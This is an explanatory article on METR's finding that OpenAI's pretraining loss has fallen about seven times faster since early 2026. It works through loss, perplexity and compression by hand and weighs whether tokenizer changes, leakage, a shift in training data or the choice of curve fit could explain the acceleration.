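# METR's finding that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen seven times faster since early 2026

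## What is pretraining loss, and what did METR find?

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text it was not trained on; a lower loss means better predictions. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss for 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 (2022) onward, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Two days later, Cotra and Denain reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The cause of the acceleration is disputed.

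The second post comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and whether they could escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham contributed to the post. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

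Pachocki points to a steep acceleration in 2026, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The cause is less clear. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, a possibility that Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions but doubts. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) treats the fall as real but thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and gained two years of ordinary research progress more or less at once.

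### How a language model comes to predict text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. For the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a good rule of thumb is four bytes of text per token, or about four English characters. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) uses this rule to estimate that GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text come to about 10 billion tokens. Other tokenizers split the same text into more or fewer tokens, so an average per token can change with the tokenizer even if the model predicts no better.

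Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Greene (2026) describes the process in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, start at random. At each position in the text, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After many repetitions, the weights encode many regularities of spelling, grammar, fact and argument, because these all help the model predict the next token.

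The result is a base model, which is good at continuing documents but rather poor at being an assistant. Given a question, it may write more questions, as if it were writing an exam. The later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into something people can use. The most important of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

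The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, roughly divides the roles as follows: pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model that connects it to tools) lets it use that knowledge. Pretraining loss concerns only the first of these.

### Loss and perplexity, worked by hand

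To measure the loss of a base model, researchers take a held-out dataset, meaning text that they have kept out of training. Otherwise a model could score well by having memorised the answers. OpenAI's held-out text comes from its own codebase. The researchers run the model over the text and record, at each position, the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is then

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(actual next token | preceding text)

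where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Perplexity is exp(L), the exponential of the loss. It follows that the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, which is why OpenAI's chart carries the label "log-perplexity". (The AI search company of the same name has nothing to do with it.)

Suppose the held-out text contains a function that computes an average and ends with the line `return total / count`, which the tokenizer splits into four tokens. Given the rest of the function, the model assigns these tokens the made-up probabilities below.

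| Actual next token | Probability from the model | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| `total` | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| `/` | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| `count` | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The right-hand column adds up to 4.135. Dividing by four gives a loss of 1.03, and exp(1.03) gives a perplexity of about 2.8. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The geometric mean of the four probabilities it gave the right tokens (the fourth root of their product) was one over 2.8, or about 36%. Their ordinary average was 45%.

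More than half of the loss in this example comes from one token, `count`. The programmer could as well have written `n` or `len`, so the model divided its probability among several names. If a better model raised the probability of `count` from 0.10 to 0.20, the loss would drop from 1.03 to 0.86. Making the model completely certain of the division sign would lower the loss by less than 0.06. Because of the logarithm, tokens that the model considered very unlikely add heavily to the loss, and progress comes largely from raising their probabilities. Ivanov points out an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

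According to overfeed.news's summary, Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The size of these differences depends on which logarithm OpenAI used. Raschka describes the values on the chart as averages of the natural logarithm, so the unit is nats per token. (With base-2 logarithms, all the percentages would be higher; for example, 0.91 would mean 53%.) In nats, the figures translate as follows.

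| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% |
| 0.76 (later model) | 2.14 | 47% |

The increase from 40% to 47% is for a single token, and these increases multiply over a passage. Over 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, a difference of 0.15 nats per token adds up to 15 nats, and exp(15) is about 3.3 million. For a passage of that length and average difficulty, the model with a loss of 0.76 therefore gives the programmers' actual text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 did.

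The same conversion from loss to probability applies to METR's finding. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, which raised the typical probability of the right token by roughly 2% of its value each year. Since then, the loss has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, which raises that probability by roughly 17% of its value each year.

### Why better prediction is better compression

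Pachocki describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large body of data. The equivalence is exact and goes back to Claude Shannon's work on information theory in the 1940s. Compression shrinks a file by giving short codes to common things and long codes to rare ones. Assigning those codes well requires knowing what is likely to come next, which a language model predicts.

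Arithmetic coding, the method Greene uses, shows how the conversion works. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible next tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability under the model. In the example above, `return` gets half of the interval. The sender keeps that half and divides it among the candidates for the second token in the same way. After four tokens, the remaining interval has a width of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.016. Any number inside it identifies the whole line, and the wider the interval, the fewer digits it takes to write one. The theoretical minimum is −log₂(0.016), just under 6 bits. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and recovers each token by checking which share contains the number.

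The lower the probability the model assigned to a token, the more the interval narrows and the more bits that token adds to the code. A confident correct prediction adds almost none. Greene notes that over long texts the method comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum. That minimum is the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities, the same sum that goes into the loss. Pretraining loss is therefore the average code length per token, in nats; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

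For OpenAI's models, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 converts to about 1.31 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 converts to about 1.10 bits. A million tokens of the company's code would compress to about 164 kilobytes with the first model and 137 with the second. Uncompressed, the same code might take up 4 megabytes, assuming roughly four bytes per token. The compressed sizes exclude the model itself, which the receiver must already have.

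All this is mathematics and undisputed in the debate, but the step from compression to intelligence is an empirical bet. The reasoning is that simple patterns only improve prediction so far. A model can learn from spelling and syntax that a variable name follows a division sign, but to predict that the name is probably `count`, it has to keep track of what the function is for. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the team behind GPT-4.5 reasoned this way, treating a model that predicts unseen data well as one that has found structure in the world. It also reports that the team preferred loss to task-based benchmarks as its core measure.

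### Why researchers watch this number

Once models score near the top of a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, its scores no longer show which model is better. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports Pachocki's argument that measures of specific abilities quickly lose their usefulness as models improve, while perplexity has stayed "informative". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) agrees that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, but opposes making it the only measure. Loss also has a floor, because some choices in any text are arbitrary, such as naming a variable `count` rather than `n`, and no model could predict them with certainty. But nobody knows where that floor is for OpenAI's code, and the newest models have kept improving.

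Loss also captures small gains that a test would miss. Suppose a model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 10%, but still gives a wrong one a higher probability. A test that marks only the final answer would record zero both times, while the loss on that token would fall by 2.3. Partly for this reason, loss tends to change smoothly as developers add data, computing power and weights, so they can use small training runs to estimate how a large and very expensive one will turn out. Kaplan, who has reservations about basing limits on loss, calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

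*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) argues that models make sudden conceptual advances throughout training, and that the smooth loss curve hides most of them because it reduces all variation to a single number. A fall in loss shows that prediction improved somewhere in the text, but not which skill improved, or whether the gain came from a deeper understanding of programs or from greater familiarity with the house style.

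Pachocki links productive step-by-step reasoning to a loss at about GPT-4's level, in Abu-Fadel's account, and "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics to a loss below 0.8. This suggests that loss tracks abilities people care about, but the evidence comes from one company, and OpenAI was also changing its post-training over the same years, which may explain some of the gains.

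Ivanov ran a broader check on 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He computed the loss of their base models, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and used it together with release date to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Release date explained part of this, since among models with equal loss, later ones scored about 7 points higher per year.

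Post-training probably explains much of that gap, and pretraining loss does not capture its effects. The measure scores the base model's immediate prediction of each token in an existing text. Reasoning models get much of their advantage from writing out intermediate steps before they answer, which this test does not allow. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki himself made the point that such reasoning does not lower perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase says the measure therefore misses "at least half the picture". It reads OpenAI's chart as evidence that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, while the loss of its base models hardly changed.

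## What did OpenAI publish, and could the measurements mislead?

AI companies usually keep their pretraining loss secret because publishing it would reveal their progress to competitors. Pachocki writes that OpenAI considered this risk and decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing models across companies and informing safety standards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while.

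OpenAI chose the measure, the test text and when to publish, and it had a proposal to support. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the chart is the main public evidence that pretraining has sped up, and several features of the measurement could have distorted its curve.

### Thirteen models and one codebase

The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and includes an unreleased internal model. OpenAI tested all of them on the same held-out text. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki gives GPT-3.5's loss on the "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that OpenAI previously used other datasets and went back to run its old models on this one. Using the same text for every model is the right approach, because losses measured on different texts would be a poor guide to progress.

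OpenAI measures loss on its own code because public text is hard to keep out of training data. Benchmark questions, or close variants of them, often appear in the training data of models that learn from much of the internet. Weights & Biases reports that the GPT-4.5 team therefore tested on private text, such as the company's monorepo (a single repository that holds its code), and deliberately excluded that text from training. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so OpenAI was already using this kind of test a year before the loss began to fall faster. It did not choose this kind of test after seeing the result, although the exact files may have changed since.

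Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because the code is private and outsiders also lack the models. The AI company Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* compares the loss of several base models on private code, but only those whose weights Magic could download. That excludes the base models behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, which are not openly available.

The table below combines the figures that overfeed.news reports from Pachocki's post with Mowshowitz's reading of the chart.

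| Model | Release | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | similar to GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | little different from GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.3 | early 2026 | start of the new decline |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | similar to GPT-4.5 |
| Model with the first "groundbreaking results in mathematics" | 2026 | about 0.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | far below GPT-5.2 |
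| Internal model | unreleased | below GPT-6.2 Astra |

The model at 0.76 may be GPT-6.2 Astra or a closely related model. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model that shares its pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Apart from GPT-4.5, the curve stays almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and the new decline begins with GPT-5.3. If GPT-4.5 already matched GPT-5.5, which came out at least a year later, the first part of the 2026 decline only brought OpenAI's main line of models to a loss the company had already reached. The later part, down to GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model, took the loss lower than OpenAI had reached before.

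### What the chart leaves out

The chart has dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Readers could then tell whether the 2026 models continue the old curve, which would mean that OpenAI simply used more compute, or lie below it, which would mean that its methods or data had improved. The chart with dates can't distinguish between these explanations. It also omits each model's size and the make-up of its training data.

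The chart's dates could also mislead. Raschka describes the horizontal axis as "release or evaluation date", and a model's release can come long after its pretraining. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were released 11 months apart. If OpenAI had taken seven months to release GPT-5.2 after training it, but only two months for Astra, their training would have ended 16 months apart, and the true rate of decline between them would be about a third lower than the chart suggests. A shorter delay for newer models could therefore make a bend look sharper, and competition gives companies a reason to shorten it. The change in delay could not create the fall in loss, because it affects only the points' horizontal positions.

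### What an artefact would have to explain

Mowshowitz doubts Toby Ord's suggestion that the graph's shape is an artefact, but concedes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. The exchange leaves the mechanism unresolved.

To explain the faster decline, a change in measurement procedure would have to coincide with the bend, which Cotra and Denain place in February 2026. It would also have to be large enough. At the rate they fitted, loss falls by about 0.12 nats per token in the nine months from then to November. A single change produces one step, after which the curve should continue as before, whereas Mowshowitz describes a decline that starts with GPT-5.3, reaches much lower with GPT-6.2 and continues with the internal model. With so few models after the bend, one step plus some ordinary progress could still look like a steeper slope, but one step would not easily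 account for all of these drops.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the measurement tracks something real. First, it shows a lower loss for GPT-4.5 than for the models around it, as expected for a larger model. Second, gw points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to when the trend bends. Brockman had a product to promote, but his remark did not depend on how OpenAI measures loss on its codebase. If the bend were an artefact, it would have coincided by chance with the company's report of a jump in its pretraining.

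This makes it unlikely that the whole acceleration is a measurement artifact, though part of it could be. The factor of seven depends as much on how slowly loss fell in the earlier years as on how quickly it has fallen since early 2026.

### The change of tokenizer

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about 200,000, with GPT-4o in May 2024. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. The general problem is well known, and *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) raises it as an objection to any limit based on perplexity.

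The 20-byte line `return total / count`, used earlier to calculate a loss by hand, shows why. The tokenizer in that example split it into four tokens, and the model gave the last two, `/` and `count`, probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10. Suppose another tokenizer has a single token for `/ count`. A model that predicts code equally well would give that token a probability of 0.80 × 0.10, or 0.08.

| | Cut into four tokens | Cut into three tokens |
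|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole line | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Total loss, in nats | 4.135 | 4.135 |
| Loss per token | 1.03 | 1.38 |
| Loss per byte | 0.207 | 0.207 |

The model predicts the line equally well in both cases, but its loss per token is a third higher with the second tokenizer because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. Dividing by bytes instead removes this effect, since a file has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer is used. Researchers who compare models from different developers routinely make this kind of correction, as Ivanov did for the 19 open models.

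Real tokenizers differ much less than the two in the example. Suppose o200k splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens than cl100k does. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token would then be 0.96 per o200k token, because o200k's tokens are longer. A later model that scored 0.91 with o200k would predict the code about 5% better than GPT-4, but an uncorrected chart would show no progress.

The error therefore falls in 2024 and hides progress, so it could not have made the loss drop in 2026. It could have made the preceding years look flatter than they were, which would inflate the contrast. On METR's fitted line, the loss fell by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. An extra 0.045 of hidden improvement would make that early decline more than one and a half times as steep and reduce the factor of seven to roughly four. The 5% is an assumption, and OpenAI may have already corrected for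 the switch. Still, because the early decline was so small, even a modest error in those years can change the ratio substantially.

A new tokenizer could explain the recent fall only if OpenAI adopted it in early 2026 and it cuts code into more tokens. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would require about a fifth more tokens for the same files. Such a tokenizer would be an odd choice, since extra tokens make a model slower and more expensive to run. The switch would also produce a single drop, unless OpenAI repeatedly changed the tokenizer in the same direction.

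### The small held-out sample

A small sample makes any average less certain, but it affects comparisons between models less, because every model is tested on the same text. If the sample happens to contain unusually difficult code, it raises the loss of both GPT-4 and GPT-6.2, and most of the error cancels out when one compares them.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the difference in loss between two models varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The standard error of the average difference over N tokens is then 1/√N. For 10,000 tokens, or about a thousand lines of code, it is 0.01, far below the fall of 0.12 that needs explaining. Chance alone would be a plausible explanation only if the sample had fewer than about 300 tokens, or some 30 lines. (Tokens from one file are not independent, so the real sample would have to be larger, but OpenAI has a whole company's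 code to draw on.) Chance is also unlikely to shift the results of one model after another in the same direction. It could still obscure small differences within the flat stretch, such as which of two neighbouring models did better.

The more serious concern is that the sample may not be representative, because it contains the work of one company's programmers, with that company's habits and favourite tools. Magic used a broader sample, testing models on its own code and on private codebases it had acquired. A narrow sample can give a distorted picture of general progress, but as long as the text stays fixed, the distortion changes only if something about the models changes.

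The age of the models' training data could distort the measurements. Code written in 2025 may use a library that did not exist when OpenAI collected the data for GPT-4. A newer model could predict calls to that library simply because its training data included the documentation. Ivanov avoided this problem by choosing test text that was more recent than the training data of every model in the study. If OpenAI's held-out code is older than the data for its newest models, those models had an advantage that could have appeared around early 2026.

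The flat stretch is evidence against a large effect from fresher training data. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of most of GPT-4's training data and October 2023 for GPT-4o, and its later models had more recent data still. Yet GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's. It would be strange if another update a few months later caused most of the recent drop, unless the held-out files depended heavily on tools from a short period just before the new models' data ended.

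### Faults in the measuring software

A model with the same weights can assign different probabilities to the same text in different software. Magic ran open models in two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, on two generations of Nvidia hardware, and found problems with some of the setups. It then asked another company, Fireworks, to check the baseline figures with its own software.

Faults like these tend to raise the loss, because garbled probabilities seldom favour the right token. Older models may be more prone to them, since a company has less reason to maintain their software. If the measured loss was too high for OpenAI's older models but correct for the 2026 models, the chart would exaggerate the fall. But the fault would have to distort the results for GPT-4 through GPT-5.2 to a similar degree, not affect the newer models, and still leave GPT-4.5 in its expected place. It would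 also explain only a single drop between the older and newer models. OpenAI monitors the loss during very expensive training runs, so it would probably have noticed a lasting error of more than 10%.

Magic took another precaution, preparing its test sets with a different parser from the one in its training pipeline. A parser is a program that turns documents into plain text, and it leaves small regularities in that text, such as the way it breaks lines. A model can learn these regularities in training and then score better on a test that contains them. The problem is more limited for OpenAI because source code is already plain text, although a pipeline can still affect how files begin, end and follow one another. If OpenAI had changed its training pipeline in early 2026 to match the test files more closely, the loss would have dropped once and then gone back to falling at its earlier rate.

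### Leakage of the held-out code

Leakage would distort the loss more. A model that has memorised a passage gives each token in it a probability near 1, so the passage adds almost nothing to the loss. If a model with GPT-4's loss of 0.91 memorised about one-sixth of the held-out text, its loss would fall to 0.76 with no other improvement, assuming the memorised text was of average difficulty.

OpenAI keeps the files themselves out of training, but similar text can still get in. Company repositories often contain copies of public libraries, and developers sometimes publish internal code later. Near-copies on the internet are harder to filter out than exact ones. Also, if OpenAI's programmers used the company's models to write some of the held-out code, later models may predict it easily because their training data contain a lot of code that the same models wrote for other people. The loss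 would then fall faster on this text than on code that people wrote without AI, even though nothing had leaked in the strict sense.

Unlike the change of tokenizer, either of these could produce a bend in early 2026. A new and larger collection of training data might have included more near-copies from GPT-5.3 onward, and AI-written code online could increase the effect with each new model. So the timing does not rule out leakage.

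Leaked code is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because one-sixth of a private codebase would have had to get past a filter designed to stop it. OpenAI also has a strong interest in preventing leaks, because it uses the measure to decide which methods work, and a contaminated test would lead it to spend money on the wrong ones. A good check would be to repeat the measurement on code that programmers wrote by hand after the newest model's training data ended, since that code could not have leaked into the data.

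### More code in the training data

Ord's second objection is that OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train with more focus on code, so they may have improved more on the code OpenAI tests than on other text. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous decisions that may bring further pretraining gains.

In this case the newer models really would predict OpenAI's code better, as the chart shows, but the fall in loss wouldn't measure how much they had improved at everything else.

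The problem arises whenever researchers use one fixed text to compare models with different training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided measuring loss for this reason. They trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and judged the results by ten fairly easy benchmarks, accepting more noise in exchange for a fairer comparison. In their experiments, better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 12 over the period, while better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs were tiny by OpenAI's standards. But if data matter anywhere near as much at full scale, differences in training data account for much of the difference between generations of models, and a test on code will favour whichever generation was trained on the most suitable code.

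Ivanov partly answered this question by measuring the loss of the study's open models on three collections of text: code, web pages and miscellaneous material. Each collection contained three datasets. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and the choice of collection hardly changed the main result. Ivanov concludes that the focus on code "doesn't matter much".

That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that part of OpenAI's improvement is specific to code. The models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights, and large models predict almost any text better than small ones. Differences in size alone would produce a strong correlation, even if one model were somewhat better at code than its general ability suggests. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 nats, and a shift towards code might account for 0.03 or 0.05 of that without noticeably weakening the correlation. Losses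 on individual datasets also agreed less well than losses on whole collections, and OpenAI's test comes from a single codebase.

A change in the training mix also fits the timing better than most of the other possibilities. OpenAI could have added more code, or better code, starting with GPT-5.3 and continuing with every model since, which would produce a steady decline after early 2026 rather than a single drop. The results in mathematics count somewhat against a gain confined to code, since they began with the model whose loss was about 0.76. But post-training may explain much of those results, and mathematics and programming draw on related skills. Measuring the same 13 models on ordinary prose would be more informative. If their loss on prose also began to fall faster in early 2026, and by a similar proportion, a shift towards code could not be the main reason.

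## How did METR get a factor of seven, and how firm is it?

The factor of seven is the ratio of two slopes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted a line with one bend, so that loss falls at one constant rate before the bend and at another after it:

L(t) = a − b₁t, up to the breakpoint τ

L(t) = a − b₁τ − b₂(t − τ), after it

Here t is time in years, a is the loss at the start, and b₁ and b₂ are the yearly rates of decline. The second segment starts at the value where the first ends.

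Such a fit estimates four numbers, a, b₁, b₂ and τ. The standard method tries many breakpoints and, for each, finds the slopes that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. It then picks the breakpoint with the smallest sum, so nobody has to decide in advance when the trend changed.

METR's fitted trend bends in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 nats per token per year before the bend and by about 0.156 after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The research group Epoch AI dates GPT-5.2 Pro to 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February 2026, so the bend coincides with the release of GPT-5.3. Don't Worry About the Vase also places the start of the faster decline at GPT-5.3.

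Cotra, Denain and Cunningham show OpenAI's unreleased internal model on their chart but leave it out of the fit. This is the cautious choice, because the model has no release date and its loss is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so including it would probably have made the second slope steeper.

### Is there a bend at all?

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is the case where b₁ equals b₂. A closer fit alone is therefore weak evidence of a bend. Predicting data left out of the fit is a harder test, and Epoch AI used it to compare several candidate curves in a study of whether AI capabilities have accelerated.

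We can run a rough version of this test with OpenAI's figures. If the model with a loss of about 0.76 is GPT-6.2 Astra and it lies on METR's line in November 2026, then the line passes through 0.88 at the bend and 0.95 at the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. If the early slope had continued, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would have been about 0.86, which is 0.10 too high. By comparison, GPT-3.5 lies about 0.04 above the early line and GPT-4 about 0.03 below it.

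The 2026 miss is roughly three times as large as these ordinary ones, so it is fairly safe to conclude that loss fell unusually far that year. The factor of seven is much less certain.

### What moves the ratio

METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The early slope is so small that minor changes to it can cover this whole range. If the later slope stays at 0.156 nats a year, a ratio of four requires an early slope of 0.039, and a ratio of ten requires 0.016. The difference between these two early slopes adds up to about 0.075 nats from the launch of ChatGPT to the bend, slightly less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

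A single model can greatly affect the fitted trend. In a made-up series, six models come out at equal intervals over three years. The first has GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99, and the other five have GPT-4's loss of 0.91. The best straight line through the six points falls by 0.019 a year, close to METR's 0.022, even though the loss doesn't improve after the first drop.

GPT-4.5 also has a large influence, because it was well ahead of the models released around the same time and came out late in the slow period. The table shows the effect of removing one model at a time after adding GPT-4.5 to the series nine months before the end, with an assumed loss of 0.86.

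| Models in the made-up early series | Fitted fall per year | Ratio if the later slope is 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.024 | 6.6 |
| Without GPT-4.5 | 0.019 | 8.2 |
| Without GPT-3.5 | 0.005 | 31 |

Starting the series at GPT-4 gives a ratio far above METR's range, even though the 2026 data are the same. The ratio is so high because its denominator, the early slope, is close to zero. The difference between the two slopes is more stable, since in all three rows loss falls 0.13 to 0.15 a year faster after the bend than before it.

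The ratio also depends on where the bend is placed. METR's second segment falls by about 0.12 between February and November 2026. If the same fall had started with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it would have taken eleven months, giving a rate of 0.13 a year and a ratio of about six. A start in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 was newly released (OpenAI, 2026), would give 0.20 a year and a ratio of about nine.

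The choice of unit makes little difference, since converting METR's line from loss to perplexity only lowers the ratio from seven to about 6.5. An uncorrected change of tokenizer in 2024 would matter more.

### The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

METR's early slope averages a quick drop and a long plateau. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell by about 0.08, more than METR's line falls in the 3.2 years from ChatGPT's launch to the bend. The speed of that drop depends on which date is used for GPT-3.5. In March 2022, OpenAI released the first models that it later called GPT-3.5. It released ChatGPT, which ran on a newer version, on 30 November. OpenAI has said that it finished training the GPT-3.5 series in early 2022. It finished training GPT-4 that August.

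| Dates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Time between them | Fall per year | Compared with 0.156 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT-3.5 release (March 2022) to GPT-4's release (March 2023) | 12 months | 0.08 | half as fast |
| ChatGPT's launch (November 2022) to GPT-4's release | 3.5 months | 0.27 | 1.8 times as fast |
| End of training (early 2022 to August 2022) | about 6 months | 0.16 | about the same |

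The last row is the fairest comparison, because a base model's loss is fixed when its pretraining ends. It is also imprecise, because "early 2022" could mean January or March, and rounding could move the fall of 0.08 by 0.01 either way. Still, OpenAI's loss has probably fallen about as fast once before. The loss of its main line of models then stayed almost level for nearly three years.

The factor changes again, to 2.7, if the 2026 pace is compared with the average for the whole period. Loss fell from 0.99 at ChatGPT's launch to 0.76 in November 2026, a drop of 0.23 in four years, or 0.058 a year. GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's and about 0.09 above a straight line between those two endpoints, so much of the later fall brought OpenAI back to that line.

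OpenAI's pretraining did improve much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. But those three years were unusually slow, so "seven times faster" does not mean seven times OpenAI's normal pace.

### Few models, and not all independent

The later slope has its own uncertainty, because it rests on perhaps half a dozen models. Its standard error is approximately

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the typical distance of a model from the line, tᵢ is each model's release date and t̄ is the average of those dates. The error shrinks when there are more models or when their dates are further apart.

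A rough estimate can use five releases: GPT-5.3 on 5 February, GPT-5.4 on 5 March, GPT-5.5 in late April, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The GPT-6 Astra date is that of Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). With these dates, the square root is about 0.67 years. If models typically lie 0.03 from the line, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly do, the slope's standard error is 0.045 a year. Two standard errors either way give a slope between about 0.07 and 0.25. Even with the early slope fixed at 0.022, the ratio could be from three to eleven, a slightly wider range than METR's.

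That calculation treats every model as separate evidence, which probably makes the standard error too small. AI companies often build several releases on one base model, or on pretraining runs that share most of their data and methods. Two releases with the same base model have the same pretraining loss, so the chart would count one training run twice, at two different dates. If the five releases came from only three independent runs, the standard error would be about 30% larger.

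Prices hint at which models are related. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests a new, larger base model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about ten weeks later and may be closely related to GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI could have had a separate pretraining run under way.

The same problem affects METR's work on Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that two unreleased models on METR's graph of capability scores for Anthropic's models have the same dates as public ones. dprkay takes them to be different checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same pretrained models.

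The varying delay between pretraining and release makes the later slope even less certain. gw infers that GPT-6.2 Astra's base model came only five or six months after Spud, which dates from around March 2026. That would put Astra's base model in August or September, two or three months before its release. If OpenAI finished the base model of GPT-5.3 just before releasing it in February, the loss fell by 0.12 in about seven months, a rate of 0.20 a year, or nine times the earlier rate. If that base model was ready in August 2025, the same fall took just over a year, and the rate drops to about 0.11 a year, or five times the earlier rate.

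### A new slope or a one-time drop

All these estimates assume that loss moved to a new steady rate. It could also have dropped by a fixed amount and then gone back to the old one. In that case, the equation after the breakpoint is

L(t) = a − b₁t − d

where d is the size of the drop. This version also has four numbers to fit (a, b₁, d and τ), so it is exactly as flexible as METR's. A fifth number would allow both a drop and a new slope.

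Mixtures of this kind have fitted other AI trends well. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it studied. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep.

dprkay reached a similar result with METR's Anthropic graph. METR had argued that a jump alone could not explain the scores. dprkay agreed, but found that a jump with Mythos, Anthropic's class of largest models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the data quite well.

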